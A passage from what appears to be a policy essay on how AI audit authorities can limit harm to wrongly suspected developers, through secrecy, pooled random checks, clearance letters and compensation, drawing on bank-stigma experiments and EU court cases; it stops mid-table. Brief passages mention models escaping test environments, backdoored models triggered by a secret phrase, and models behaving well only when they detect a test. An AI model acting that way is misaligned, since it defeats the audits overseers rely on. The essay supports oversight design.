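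Article 78 does not resolve the clash. It mainly covers information that authorities and those helping them receive, and it does not clearly ban a provider from discussing its own case. A provider that wants to stay silent also has no express exemption from securities law. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told Reuters that the industry lacks an established standard for disclosing this kind of AI behavior.

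Audit rules could follow bank supervision, where a bank may not publish its supervisory rating but must still tell investors about large losses on its loans. The rules would forbid a developer to reveal the request for its weights, but not the known defect that prompted it. Securities law would need an explicit exemption for the request, and the developer would have to stop everyone who knew of it from trading. Investors would also have to accept that they might buy shares during a secret inquiry. If legislators will not grant the exemption, the authority can at least agree on a factual statement with the developer before requesting the weights, so that neither has to write one in a hurry after a leak.

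### The case for naming suspects

Supporters of openness can point out that customers may be using a dangerous model while the authority investigates. In the base example, publishing every name would warn customers about 18 violators but harm 49 innocent developers. If each false alarm costs a developer €13 million, the middle estimate calculated earlier, the 49 would lose €637 million in total. To offset that loss, early warnings would have to prevent about €35 million in harm per violator. A warning about a dangerous model in a hospital could easily prevent that much, but one about a late copyright document probably would not. This comparison somewhat understates the case for openness, because society loses less than the developers do.

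An authority can often warn users without announcing that it suspects a violation. If the invented regulator finds that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice when the question looks like office work, it can tell customers to block such requests. Customers can act on this warning whether the developer cheated on the test or merely changed a filter. The warning still damages the developer's reputation, but it describes something the regulator has observed.

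Publicity may also deter violations. In the base example, a violator has a 90% chance of facing an escalation, and an innocent party has a 5% chance. If the authority names everyone it escalates against, breaking the rules adds 85 percentage points to the chance of a €13 million loss, which raises the expected loss by about €11 million. But if the authority can usually prove its case, naming only proven violators would deter almost as well and spare innocent parties. The argument for early naming is therefore stronger where violations are hard to prove, although innocent parties also find it hard to clear themselves in those cases.

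Secrecy can also hide favoritism. Mascellino noted that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. The October reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. An outsider cannot tell whether the AI Office also questioned Meta, saw a relevant difference between the incidents, or was more lenient. An independent reviewer with access to all three files could check this without publishing any names.

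The rules of an inquiry need less secrecy than individual cases. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews the most advanced AI systems, and objected to a confidential process. Publishing what triggers an inquiry, its steps and the audited party's rights would let outsiders criticize the procedure before it harms anyone. The authority could still withhold the exact test questions, which developers might otherwise train their models to answer.

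### Britain's plan and its retreat

In February 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, brokers and other financial firms, proposed publicly naming firms under investigation whenever this was in the public interest. Its policy had been to name them only in exceptional circumstances. The FCA argued that announcements would reassure consumers, deter misconduct, encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to come forward, and make the FCA more accountable.

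The reaction was hostile. Firms objected that the public would treat an investigation as a finding of guilt, and that a later notice of closure would not repair the damage. They had a strong point, because most of the FCA's recently closed investigations had ended without action. The first version of the plan also left harm to the firm out of the public interest test and gave firms at most about one business day's notice. Ministers and a House of Lords committee also criticised the plan.

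In November 2024, the FCA offered a softer version of its proposal, under which it would consider the harm to the firm and give it ten business days' notice. This did not win enough support, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the public interest test for regulated firms and kept its existing "exceptional circumstances" test.

The FCA's retreat suggests that a public interest test is hard to defend if it leaves out the harm a false alarm does. It does not prove that naming firms would have done more harm than good. The FCA never ran the new policy, so nobody could compare the benefits to consumers with the losses to firms. The firms also had an obvious interest in secrecy, and consumers who might have gained from an early warning could not know in advance who they were.

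The FCA kept three narrower proposals. It can confirm an investigation that the firm or another official body has already made public. It can announce investigations into suspected unauthorized business, where consumers may be dealing with an unlicensed firm. It can also publish more about what it is investigating without naming the firms.

An AI authority could use the first idea in a case like that of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have to broaden it to cover reliable press reports. The second roughly fits a developer that releases a model without legally required safety checks, because the authority can establish that the checks are missing before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Anonymous descriptions would work less well. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so "a mortgage broker" could be any of many, but an inquiry into "a leading developer whose agent breached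 another organization" would have left most readers in October 2026 with only two or three candidates.

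## Making deeper checks routine so that they reveal less

An authority that cannot hide its deep checks can make them reveal less by *pooling*, which means mixing deep checks based on suspicion with routine or random ones so that observers cannot tell them apart. If the hypothetical regulator does this, a bank that hears of its request for a developer's weights has to consider that the regulator may have chosen the developer at random.

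### How far pooling can lower suspicion

In the base example, 67 of 1,000 audits escalate, and 18 of those 67 parties are violators. The other 933 parties raise no alarm, although two of them are violators. Suppose the authority picks 20% of the 933 at random for the same deep check. This adds about 187 parties, including 0.4 violators on average, which brings the total to about 254 deep checks and 18.4 violators. An observer who learns of a deep check should then put the chance of a violation at 18.4 ÷ 253.6, or 7.3%, down from 26.9% without the random checks.

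| Parties without an alarm that get a random deep check | Deep checks per 1,000 audits | Innocent parties checked | Updated belief after a deep check | Average updated belief about innocent parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 49 | 26.9% | 1.55% |
| 5% | 114 | 96 | 15.9% | 1.75% |
| 20% | 254 | 235 | 7.3% | 1.90% |
| 50% | 534 | 515 | 3.6% | 1.97% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 2.0% | 2.00% |

Pooling can only move suspicion from one party to another, as the last column shows. Since 20 of the 1,000 parties are violators, observers who reason correctly will have an average belief of 2% that a party is a violator, whatever the design. Random checks on 20% of the parties without an alarm lower the average for violators from 24.2% to 6.7% and raise it for innocent parties from 1.55% to 1.90%.

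If harm is proportional to belief, pooling therefore does not reduce the total harm to innocent parties. Share prices come close to this case. If a proven violation would cut a developer's value by 20%, as before, then without pooling an escalation costs each of the 49 wrongly suspected developers about 5% of its value. With pooling, 235 innocent developers lose about 1% each, so the total loss is about the same. Pooling still works like insurance, because a developer that needs to raise money can cope with a 1% fall more easily than a 5% one.

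Pooling helps much more when harm starts at a threshold. The bank in the earlier example leaves a developer once the chance of a violation passes 20%, so without pooling, all 49 wrongly suspected developers would lose a customer like this bank. Randomly checking just 2.5% of the parties without an alarm, about 23 extra checks, would lower the updated chance of a violation to just under 20%, and all 49 developers would keep their contracts.

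A more cautious customer could make the same policy backfire. If a hospital leaves once it thinks a developer is 5% likely to be guilty, randomly checking 20% of the parties without an alarm would raise the number of innocent developers that lose its business from 49 to 235. The authority would have to check about a third of those parties at random for the hospital to stay with developers facing a deep check. If a developer has many customers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share that leaves equals the updated probability of guilt, so harm is again proportional to that probability. An authority should therefore ask major customers what would make them leave before it decides how many random checks to run.

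Pooling also has a downside for customers. The bank now stays with 18 violators it would otherwise have left, so the authority needs another way to warn users about a dangerous model.

### A laboratory test with banks and investors

There seem to be no experiments on pooling in AI audits. The best evidence comes from the *discount window*, through which the US Federal Reserve lends to sound banks that need cash quickly. Banks often avoid it because they fear borrowing looks like weakness. One proposed remedy, similar to pooling, is to make banks borrow at random times, whether they need the money or not. US Senator Mark Warner promised a bill along these lines in December 2023.

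Armantier and Holt (2020), in *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma*, tested the idea in a laboratory game. Six participants played banks and six played investors, and each round paired them at random:

1. Each bank privately learns its condition. It has a one-half chance of being sound with enough cash, a one-sixth chance of being sound but short of cash, and a one-third chance of being insolvent and short of cash.
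2. A bank that is short of cash can borrow at the window for a cost of 20 or sell assets for a cost of 40. Investors never see asset sales.
3. The investor may detect a loan from the window. The chance is 75% if only one bank borrows, 50% if two do and 25% if three or more do.
4. The investor decides whether to fund the bank. Funding pays the investor 100 if the bank is solvent and nothing if it is not, while refusing pays 50. The bank earns 50 if the investor funds it.

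Two-thirds of all banks are solvent, but only one-third of banks short of cash are solvent. An investor therefore does best to fund a bank it knows nothing about and to refuse one it has caught borrowing.

A bank saves 20 by borrowing instead of selling assets. If it is the only borrower, it has a 75% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 37.5, so it should not borrow. If at least three banks borrow, each has an expected loss of only 12.5, so each should borrow. The game can settle into a pattern where every bank that needs cash borrows, or into stigma, where none borrows because none wants to be the only one.

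Armantier and Holt found that neither cheaper loans nor loans that were harder to detect reduced the stigma significantly. Requiring banks to borrow at random worked much better. When each bank had a one-sixth chance of having to borrow in any round, the share of banks short of cash that chose to borrow rose from about half in the first round to between 75% and 80% by the last ten.

Random forced borrowing keeps banks from getting stuck in a pattern of avoiding the window. If no bank borrows voluntarily, the only banks at the window are those forced to borrow. Two-thirds of them are solvent, so investors should fund them, and a bank that needs cash can then borrow without fear. Having to borrow without any investor detecting it also made a bank about 35 percentage points more likely to choose to borrow in the next round.

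In one version, Armantier and Holt stopped the random borrowing after 20 rounds, and banks kept using the window for the remaining ten. In *Discount Window Stigma with Random Borrowing* (2023), they tested whether banks would keep borrowing in a crisis by introducing a sudden shock to banks' solvency or cash. Banks in need continued to borrow.

### Stigma is harder to remove than to prevent

The 2023 experiments also gave a first sign that random borrowing does not reliably remove stigma that already exists. *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* (Armantier and Holt, 2024) studied this with 216 participants. Everyone first played 15 rounds without random borrowing, long enough for stigma to form. The share of banks that would borrow when short of cash fell from over half to between 19% and 25%. Armantier and Holt then introduced one of three remedies for another 15 rounds.

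| Remedy | Share borrowing just before the remedy | Share borrowing in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth chance of having to borrow | 22% | 44% |
| One-third chance of having to borrow | 25% | 57% |
| Free loans | 19% | 63% |

In theory, each remedy should have ended the stigma completely. With free loans, borrowing saved a bank 40 and carried an expected loss of at most 37.5, so a bank should have borrowed whatever the other banks did. More than a third refused anyway, though the share borrowing was still rising when the experiment ended.

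Participants learned from good experiences more slowly than in the 2020 experiment. A forced loan that no investor detected raised the chance of voluntary borrowing by only 12 to 15 percentage points, compared with 35 in 2020. Bad experiences had a larger effect. When an investor detected a voluntary loan, the chance of borrowing in the next round fell by about 25 percentage points, and it made little difference whether the investor then refused to fund the bank.

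The abstract of the later journal version, also titled *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, adds the more hopeful result that opening a new lending facility alongside the old one can reduce stigma. An AI authority should therefore start random deep checks before its first escalation becomes news. An authority that starts late may do better to create a new kind of check than to add random cases to one that observers already associate with guilt.

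### What real banks pay to avoid the window

Laboratory participants risk a few dollars, but banks have paid large sums to avoid the Federal Reserve's discount window. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) compares the window with the Term Auction Facility, a program through which the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans in December 2007. The same banks could use both programs and pledge the same assets as collateral. Window loans were at least as good, since banks received the money sooner and could repay early.

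A bank that lost the auction could still borrow at the window, so it had no financial reason to bid above the window's interest rate. More than half of the participating banks did so anyway. On average, banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points above the window's rate to avoid borrowing there, and 1.26 points above it after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024, revised March 2026) extended the evidence to 2014–2024. It counted federal funds loans, which are overnight loans without collateral, that cost banks more than borrowing from the window. Over the ten years, banks paid $1.6 billion more than they would have paid at the window. Smaller US banks were the most affected, taking 48.6% of their federal funds at rates above the window's from June 2023 to July 2024.

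Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, objected that this comparison leaves out collateral. A bank has to pledge collateral at the window but not in the federal funds market, so it may pay more to keep its assets free. Scott also noted that the evidence rests on a narrow set of trades. Across all banks, only 1.6% of federal funds cost more than a window loan in the year after the banking crisis of March 2023. During that crisis, borrowing from the window rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion in six days, so any stigma may fade when a bank's survival is at stake.

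The objection about collateral weakens the recent estimates more than the earlier one, because the auctions of 2007–2008 accepted the same collateral as the window. Even in the recent period, collateral probably explains only part of the premium. In the spring of 2023, banks that overpaid could have borrowed 76% of the money from the window against collateral they had already pledged there. About two-thirds of the collateral behind window loans that year was assets such as consumer and commercial loans, which private lenders usually do not accept, so banks gave up little by pledging it. Scott's other point is harder to answer. The studies show that some banks pay to avoid the window, but they do not show that this makes banks fail.

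Observers may also be wrong about what borrowing means. In the 2014–2024 data, 0.7% of all banks failed, compared with 0.4% of those that borrowed from the window and 2.4% of those that paid extra to avoid it. This may be partly because the window's main program accepts only sound banks. Even so, an investor who treated borrowing as a sign of weakness would have avoided the safer banks. An AI authority could reduce similar mistakes by publishing, in large enough totals, how many of its deep checks find a violation.

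### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Much of the stigma in the experiments consisted of banks choosing not to borrow from the window. A developer cannot avoid a mandatory check in this way, because the authority chooses whom to check. The habits that made banks slow to return to the window would therefore not stop an authority from introducing random checks quickly.

Random borrowing worked mainly by changing how the banks behaved. They became more willing to borrow after a forced loan that no investor detected, and they imitated other banks that borrowed. The investors' behavior is more relevant to AI and less encouraging. They still refused to fund most of the borrowers they detected. In the 2024 experiment, a one-sixth chance of forced borrowing raised the share of investors willing to fund a detected bank only from 19% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

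The investors had good reason to refuse. If every bank in need borrows and one-sixth of all banks have to borrow, only about 43% of borrowers are solvent, and funding them pays only if more than 50% are. An AI developer whose deep check is already known needs the observers themselves to change their minds, so the authority has to run enough random checks to move their updated belief past their threshold.

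Forced borrowing also costs a bank little, because the bank pays some interest but gets cash in return. A developer that faces a random deep check loses weeks of engineers' time and has to give outsiders some access to its weights, so an authority cannot add random checks as freely as a central bank can require loans.

The comparison is closer where a developer has a choice, such as whether to report its own incident or accept a voluntary evaluation. If developers think that only those in trouble report or volunteer, each may hold back for fear of being the only one to do it.

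### Designs for AI audits

An AI authority can make deep checks look ordinary in at least five ways. Each has drawbacks and leaves clues that observers could use to identify the real suspects.

By the arithmetic above, *random deep checks* on 20% of the parties without an alarm add 187 deep checks per 1,000 audits, nearly quadrupling the total, but reach only 0.4 more violators. The case for them therefore depends mostly on how much stigma they prevent, which is covered in the later comparison of full costs.

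Even with random checks, observers can infer suspicion if suspected developers behave differently. Suppose 60% of developers under suspicion hire specialist lawyers, but only 5% of those picked at random do. An observer who learns of both the deep check and the lawyers should put the chance of a violation at 21.8%, and the bank would leave. The length of a check can also reveal suspicion. If random checks take three weeks and suspicion-based ones take three months, an observer should put the chance of a violation back at 26.9% for any developer still under examination in the fourth week.

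To prevent this, the authority can give every deep check the same minimum length, the same staff and the same list of required access. It can also refuse to tell the developer why it is there, so that the developer cannot leak the reason. But a developer that does not know about the gap in its test results cannot explain that it changed a filter. If the authority began every deep check by asking about recent changes to the model, the developer could mention the filter then.

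When there are only twelve developers, the number of checks can also reveal that one is under suspicion. If the regulator always adds two random checks to those prompted by suspicion, observers who count three will know that one developer is a suspect. The regulator could instead run exactly three deep checks in every round, taking suspected developers first and filling the remaining places at random. With the base example's rates, the updated belief about each of the three would be about 7%. More than three alarms would exceed the quota. If alarms are independent, this should happen in fewer than one round in a hundred, but a single faulty test could set off several at once.

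An AI authority could also follow the example of the Federal Reserve's auctions by starting all its deep checks on the same few dates each year. Banks approached the central bank as a group, on fixed dates, and had to wait three days for their money, so taking part did not signal an urgent need. A fully subscribed auction also had at least ten winners. With fixed dates, however, a suspected developer might have weeks to hide evidence, so the authority would still need an emergency procedure, and using it would reveal serious suspicion.

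*A guaranteed deep check for everyone in each cycle* removes the signal from being checked, because innocent parties are as likely to be checked as violators. The updated belief therefore stays at 2%. In the base example, the authority would have to run 1,000 deep checks instead of 67. This may be too expensive for a regulator that supervises many small companies, but a regulator with twelve developers could cover them all in a year with one check a month.

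If deeper checks were routine, observers would look for meaning in their order and length. American depositors did this in March 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country to stop a panic and vowed to reopen only the sound ones. *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025) reports that nearly 11,000 of more than 18,000 commercial banks were open again five days after the closure ended. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (2023), by the same researchers, found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later, and that the stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade.

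Roosevelt's promise gave depositors a reason to draw conclusions from the order in which banks reopened, so 1933 is not a fair test of a schedule drawn by lot. It does show that treating everyone alike at the start is not enough if some finish visibly later than others. An AI authority could announce all its results on the same day. It would also have to decide how to respond to a serious trigger mid-cycle. With a yearly schedule, waiting for the developer's next turn would take six months on average, while an early visit would be an obvious escalation.

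*Questioning a whole class of developers at once* is much cheaper. The invented regulator could ask all twelve developers to list every change to their content filters in the past three months, instead of asking only one about the gap in its results. If the twelfth developer's answer explains the gap, the inquiry can end without anyone outside the regulator knowing there was a suspect. The EU's AI Office sent questions to many providers in August 2026, though it did not say it was looking for any particular one.

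Eleven developers would have to answer a question that does not concern them, and the regulator would have to read their answers. The question could also warn every developer about what the regulator's tests can detect. Observers can work out which company prompted the question if it fits only one. For example, the regulator might ask the whole industry about AI agents escaping from test environments a week after one developer reported such an escape. Follow-up questions are another clue, because the regulator will usually send them only to companies whose answers were unsatisfactory. The regulator could reduce this risk by also sending follow-up questions to a few randomly chosen developers.

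*Neutral names for stages*, such as "level 2 review" instead of "investigation", take almost no effort to adopt and probably achieve little on their own. In 2003, the Federal Reserve divided its discount window loans into new categories, called the main one "primary credit" and stopped asking sound banks why they needed the money. Banks still made little use of it. In August 2007, the Fed declared that borrowing would be a sign of strength, again with little effect.

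The Term Auction Facility also had a new name, and it attracted many borrowers at once. But the Federal Reserve had also changed how it set the interest rate and how and when banks received the money, so the borrowing can't be attributed to the name alone. *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (2023) models why the auctions and the discount window carried different stigma although they had the same borrowing requirements.

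Observers will learn what a neutral name means from the cases it covers. If every proven violator has first gone through a "level 2 review" and few innocent developers have, customers will soon fear that phrase as much as "investigation". A neutral name is more useful when it covers both random and suspicion-based checks, because the authority can then truthfully confirm that a review is under way without revealing which kind it is.

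*Standing invitations* let the authority run a deep check at any time without giving a reason. Romania's invitation to nuclear inspectors in 1992 caused little alarm, but that was a single request about a former government's conduct. A developer would issue a standing invitation before any suspicion arose, and the authority would not have to justify each visit in public. But the developer would give up some of its power to contest a request and would have to trust the authority not to misuse its access.

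If the authority uses an invitation only when it has a suspicion, the visit reveals as much as any other escalation, so the authority has to visit at random times too. A voluntary scheme could also become compulsory in practice through unraveling, since customers would wonder why the last few developers had not issued invitations. Withdrawing an invitation would look even worse than never issuing one.

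Strong companies may not be able to make a check respectable by volunteering for it. In March 2020, the eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system announced that they had all borrowed from the discount window to encourage others to use it. Armantier and colleagues found that three days later, US banks still borrowed 83% of their federal funds at rates above the window's. This was a hard test, because the pandemic had just thrown markets into turmoil. But everyone knew that the eight banks were borrowing to set an example, so their loans were little evidence of why a weaker bank might borrow. If the most trusted AI developers are the first to invite deeper checks, customers could likewise discount the gesture.

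Invitations do have a practical benefit that does not depend on observers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describes an "anticipatory stigma" that keeps banks from preparing to use the discount window. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both tried to borrow from it as they neared failure in March 2023, but poor preparation limited how much they could get and how quickly. A developer that has never arranged secure access to its weights could have similar trouble when the regulator asks for them, and even if it is innocent, the delay could look like an attempt to hide something. If its invitation includes a yearly rehearsal, the developer can fix such problems before anyone has reason to suspect it.

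## Clearing and compensating a party that was wrongly suspected

In the base example, 49 of the 67 parties that face an escalation have broken no rule. Secrecy and pooling will protect some of them, but others will lose customers while the authority investigates. Keeping a false suspicion out of the news is much easier than correcting it later, so the earliest remedies in a case are usually the cheapest.

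### A chance to answer, and a deadline

The developer in the opening example could explain its odd test results by showing that it changed a filter. If the regulator gave it five working days to do so before telling anyone else, the case might end without stigma. A guilty developer could use those days to rewrite its records, so the regulator should first copy them, or at least order the developer to preserve them.

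EU law guarantees an AI provider a hearing, but it comes after proceedings have opened, when the press may already have reported them. The European Commission's procedural regulation lets the provider answer preliminary findings in up to 50 pages plus annexes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives a suspected state a chance to clear itself before an inspection. Gade (2013) explains in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* that a state with a doubt about another can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to obtain an explanation from it. If the explanation is inadequate, the OPCW can have a group of experts examine the available information. But a state can also skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection at once. The suspected state may then get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

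The authority also needs a deadline for finishing its inquiry. The EU regulation sets time limits for providers but none for the inquiry itself, apart from the limitation period on fines, which can reach ten years. Under the middle estimate of stigma cost calculated earlier, a six-month false alarm costs the developer €13 million. If it lasted three years, about the average for an SEC investigation, the same formula would give €38 million.

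If cases closed automatically at the deadline, a guilty developer would have a reason to stall. To prevent this, the authority can pause the deadline whenever the developer is late with documents or access. If the authority needs more time, it should have to justify the extension to an independent reviewer.

### What a closing letter can prove

Three kinds of official closure show how much, or how little, such a document can do for an innocent party.

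| | EU closing decision | SEC termination letter | FDA close-out letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the authority issues it | It opened proceedings but found no grounds for a fine | Its staff do not intend to recommend enforcement | It has verified that a company corrected the violations in a warning letter |
| What it means | No grounds to act | No action planned on present information | The violations appear to be fixed |
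| Who sees it | The provider; the regulation does not require publication | The recipient, who may publish it | Anyone, on the agency's website |
| Whether the matter can return | Yes, by a decision to reopen | Yes | Yes, if a later inspection finds problems |

The EU decision comes from Article 6 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission can reopen a case if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The article gives these as examples, so the Commission may have other reasons to reopen. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it means the provider cannot promise its customers that the matter is over.

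SEC staff are even more careful, attaching a 1972 policy statement under which the letter must "in no way be construed as indicating that the party has been exonerated". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, gives more assurance. It does not accept a company's word that it has fixed a problem, and it publishes both the warning letter and the close-out letter. But the close-out letter is for companies that had a problem, so an AI authority that used one after a false alarm would imply that an innocent developer had done something wrong and then corrected it.

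"No grounds to act" is weaker than "compliant" because an authority can lack grounds when the party is innocent, when the evidence is too thin, or when the rule may not cover what the party did. In the EU, the Commission can also declare that there are no further grounds for action after a provider promises to reduce a risk. A customer who sees only that phrase cannot tell an innocent provider from one that had a dangerous model and agreed to change it.

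The value of a closing letter depends on how many violators the deep check catches. In the base example, 18 of the 67 parties facing an escalation are violators. Suppose the deep check never finds a violation where there is none, and the authority closes every case in which the check finds nothing.

| Share of the 18 violators that the deep check catches | Violators among the closed cases | Chance that a party with a closed case is a violator |
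|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 26.9% |
| 50% | 9 | 15.5% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6.8% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.8% |

The deep check has to catch about 94% of violators for a closing letter to return an innocent developer's estimated probability of violation to its original 2%. Customers may stay even if the check catches fewer. The bank, which leaves if the probability is above 20%, would stay if the check caught a third of violators. The more cautious hospital, which leaves if it is above 5%, would want a check that catches 86%. An authority would therefore make its closing letters more useful by publishing how often its deep checks catch planted violations.

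An AI audit can rarely prove that a developer hid nothing. Inspectors can examine the weights they receive, but the developer may have kept another copy or may serve a different version to customers. Even if a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a dangerous reply, inspectors can only be 95% confident that it gives dangerous replies to fewer than one such question in 1,000. If customers ask it a million similar questions a day, it could still give almost 1,000 dangerous replies a day. The test is also weak evidence about a model trained to misbehave only when given a secret phrase, or to behave well when it recognizes a test.

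A closing letter is more convincing if the authority can explain the trigger. Suppose the regulator runs the twelfth developer's model without the filter, and the model refuses exam questions and buried questions equally often. This result removes the reason for suspecting this developer more than the other eleven, though it doesn't prove that the developer follows every rule.

### Publishing the clearance and correcting the record

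For the opening example, a useful public clearance might read:

> We requested this model's weights because it refused fewer dangerous requests in one test than in another. The developer had changed a content filter between the tests, which explains the difference. When we repeated both tests without the filter, the model refused equally often in each. We found no breach of the testing rules. We did not examine the developer's other models.

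The last sentence may disappoint the developer, but it makes the rest more credible and protects the authority if someone later finds a problem in another model.

The authority should publish a statement clearing the developer and make it as prominent as the original suspicion. If the suspicion never became public, publishing the statement would reveal that suspicion, so the authority should instead give the developer a signed copy to show to anyone who has heard a rumor.

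Gade notes that the final report of a CWC challenge inspection goes to every member state. A wrongly accused state therefore does not have to rely on its accuser to announce that the inspectors found nothing.

Others may keep repeating the accusation after the authority has dropped it. EU data protection law partly solves this problem for individuals. An organization that corrects someone's personal data must generally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old version. Companies do not have this right, but an AI authority could adopt the same practice. It would keep a list of the regulators, customers and experts it had told about an escalation, and send all of them the result.

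Although it cannot make newspapers rewrite old articles, it can give each publicly known case a permanent web page showing its current status, so that a journalist or a customer's compliance department finds the clearance along with the headline. Some customers will never check the page, which is one reason the developer may still need financial compensation.

### Damages after leaks and press releases

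The main EU precedent on financial compensation comes from a European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) inquiry into contracts at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2002 and 2003, OLAF sent files implicating two senior Eurostat officials, Yves Franchet and Daniel Byk, to judicial authorities in Luxembourg and France without telling either man. Leaks to the press presented them as guilty.

The two men sued the Commission, of which OLAF is part. In July 2008, the Court of First Instance (2008) awarded them €56,000 for the harm to their honor and reputation. They had asked for €1 million, according to Courthouse News. The Commission did not appeal.

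The claimants had to show unlawful conduct, damage, and a causal link between the two. The conduct had to be a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals. Simone White, a legal officer at OLAF, explains in *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance* that the seriousness of a breach depends on how much discretion the authority had. If it had wide discretion, it must have "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on that discretion. If it had little or none, any breach may be enough.

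*CJEU*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), quotes the judgment, in which the court held that OLAF had no discretion about preventing leaks that violate fundamental rights, so the leaks were a serious breach. OLAF could sometimes delay telling a suspect about an inquiry, but only by following a fixed procedure, which it had not done. The court faulted a Commission press release of July 2003 but not the OLAF director's naming of the two men before a committee of the European Parliament.

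The court ruled on how the authorities had treated Franchet and Byk, not on whether the two had mismanaged anything. An innocent party would therefore get nothing if the authority had suspected it lawfully and discreetly, even though a guilty party could win damages for a leak.

OLAF lost a similar case in 2025. In May 2020, it published a press release accusing a Greek researcher of fraud. The release left out her name but included her age, nationality, gender and the fact that her father worked at the university. The General Court awarded her €50,000 (Wahl, 2025, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). The court found that these details made her identifiable and that the word "fraud" implied her guilt before any court had ruled. Greek courts found her innocent of all OLAF's charges.

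Her case also shows that a court can hold an agency responsible for harm that came about through other people's actions. A university had withdrawn its offer of a professorship, citing OLAF's allegations. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that newspapers printing her full name did not break the causal link between the press release and the harm. An AI authority that describes a suspect without naming it could likewise be responsible for what happens when journalists identify it.

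These precedents matter directly for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They are a weaker guide to how much a developer would receive. The two rulings compensated people for injured reputations, but a developer would mostly claim lost profits. The developer would have to prove that customers left because of the authority's unlawful publicity and not because of a lawful inquiry or the unusual test result. The two awards total €106,000, less than 1% of the €13 million in the middle estimate. The researcher also waited more than five years, and the General Court dismissed her claim before a higher court sent it back.

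A legislator who wants developers to have a realistic claim should write precise duties into the audit rules. If the rules require the authority to hear a developer before naming it, the developer need only show that the authority named it without hearing it first. A general duty to act proportionately would be much harder to enforce.

### The Spanish cucumbers

In a well-documented case from 2011, suspicion badly damaged an innocent industry, Spain's cucumber growers. On 26 May, during an *E. coli* outbreak that killed more than 50 people, Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. On 31 May, it reported that these bacteria were not the strain making people ill. On 10 June, German federal agencies identified sprouts as the source.

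The correction came within a week but did not bring buyers back. The actual source was still unknown, and German authorities were advising people not to eat raw cucumbers, tomatoes or lettuce. Russia banned fresh vegetables from the entire EU on 2 June, two days after Hamburg had cleared the Spanish cucumbers. Spain's growers and exporters put their losses at €200 million a week. They had a reason to give a high figure, and some of the loss would have occurred without the accusation because people were afraid to eat salads.

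The EU eventually provided €227 million for vegetable growers in many member states, including about €71 million for Spain. By the industry's estimate, Spain's share would have covered two and a half days of losses. Growers only had to show that they had been unable to sell certain vegetables during the crisis, not that Hamburg had made a mistake. The EU adopted the scheme in June, while the outbreak was still going on.

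Growers who wanted full compensation had to sue. Frunet, a Spanish supplier whose cucumbers Hamburg had tested, claimed about €2.3 million from the city. Under German law, it had to show that officials had culpably breached a duty they owed to the company. In 2015, more than four years after the warning, a Hamburg court of first instance held the city liable in principle but did not set damages. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of what a wrongly suspected company can expect to collect.

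Hamburg's position was difficult because people were dying and EU food law requires authorities to inform the public when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a food is dangerous. The cucumbers did carry harmful bacteria, although not the ones that caused the outbreak. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty if it found a real flaw in one model while investigating an accident. It should warn users about the flaw but not link it to the accident until it has evidence that they are connected.

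An AI compensation scheme could pay as quickly as the EU aid did, but it would need a different way to measure losses, because contracts a developer never won are harder to count than a grower's unsold cucumbers. The most objective measure would be how far use of the developer's model fell compared with use of similar models.

### Two companies that the Pentagon labeled

A government label can harm a company as much as an inquiry does. The US Department of Defense applied such labels to Xiaomi in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2026. Neither case was an audit, and the Anthropic designation is still in dispute, but both cases show what a company can achieve by going to court.

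In January 2021, the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Its shares fell about 10% the next day. Much of the drop was not a stigma cost, because the ban would have forced some investors to sell regardless of what they thought of the company.

Xiaomi sued and sought a preliminary injunction, which required it to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. In March, a federal judge in Washington found this evidence inadequate and blocked the listing. In May, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. The company had cleared itself in four months,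 but the US law under which it sued does not allow money damages.

In a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

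Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes:

| Claimed effect | Amount |
|---|---|
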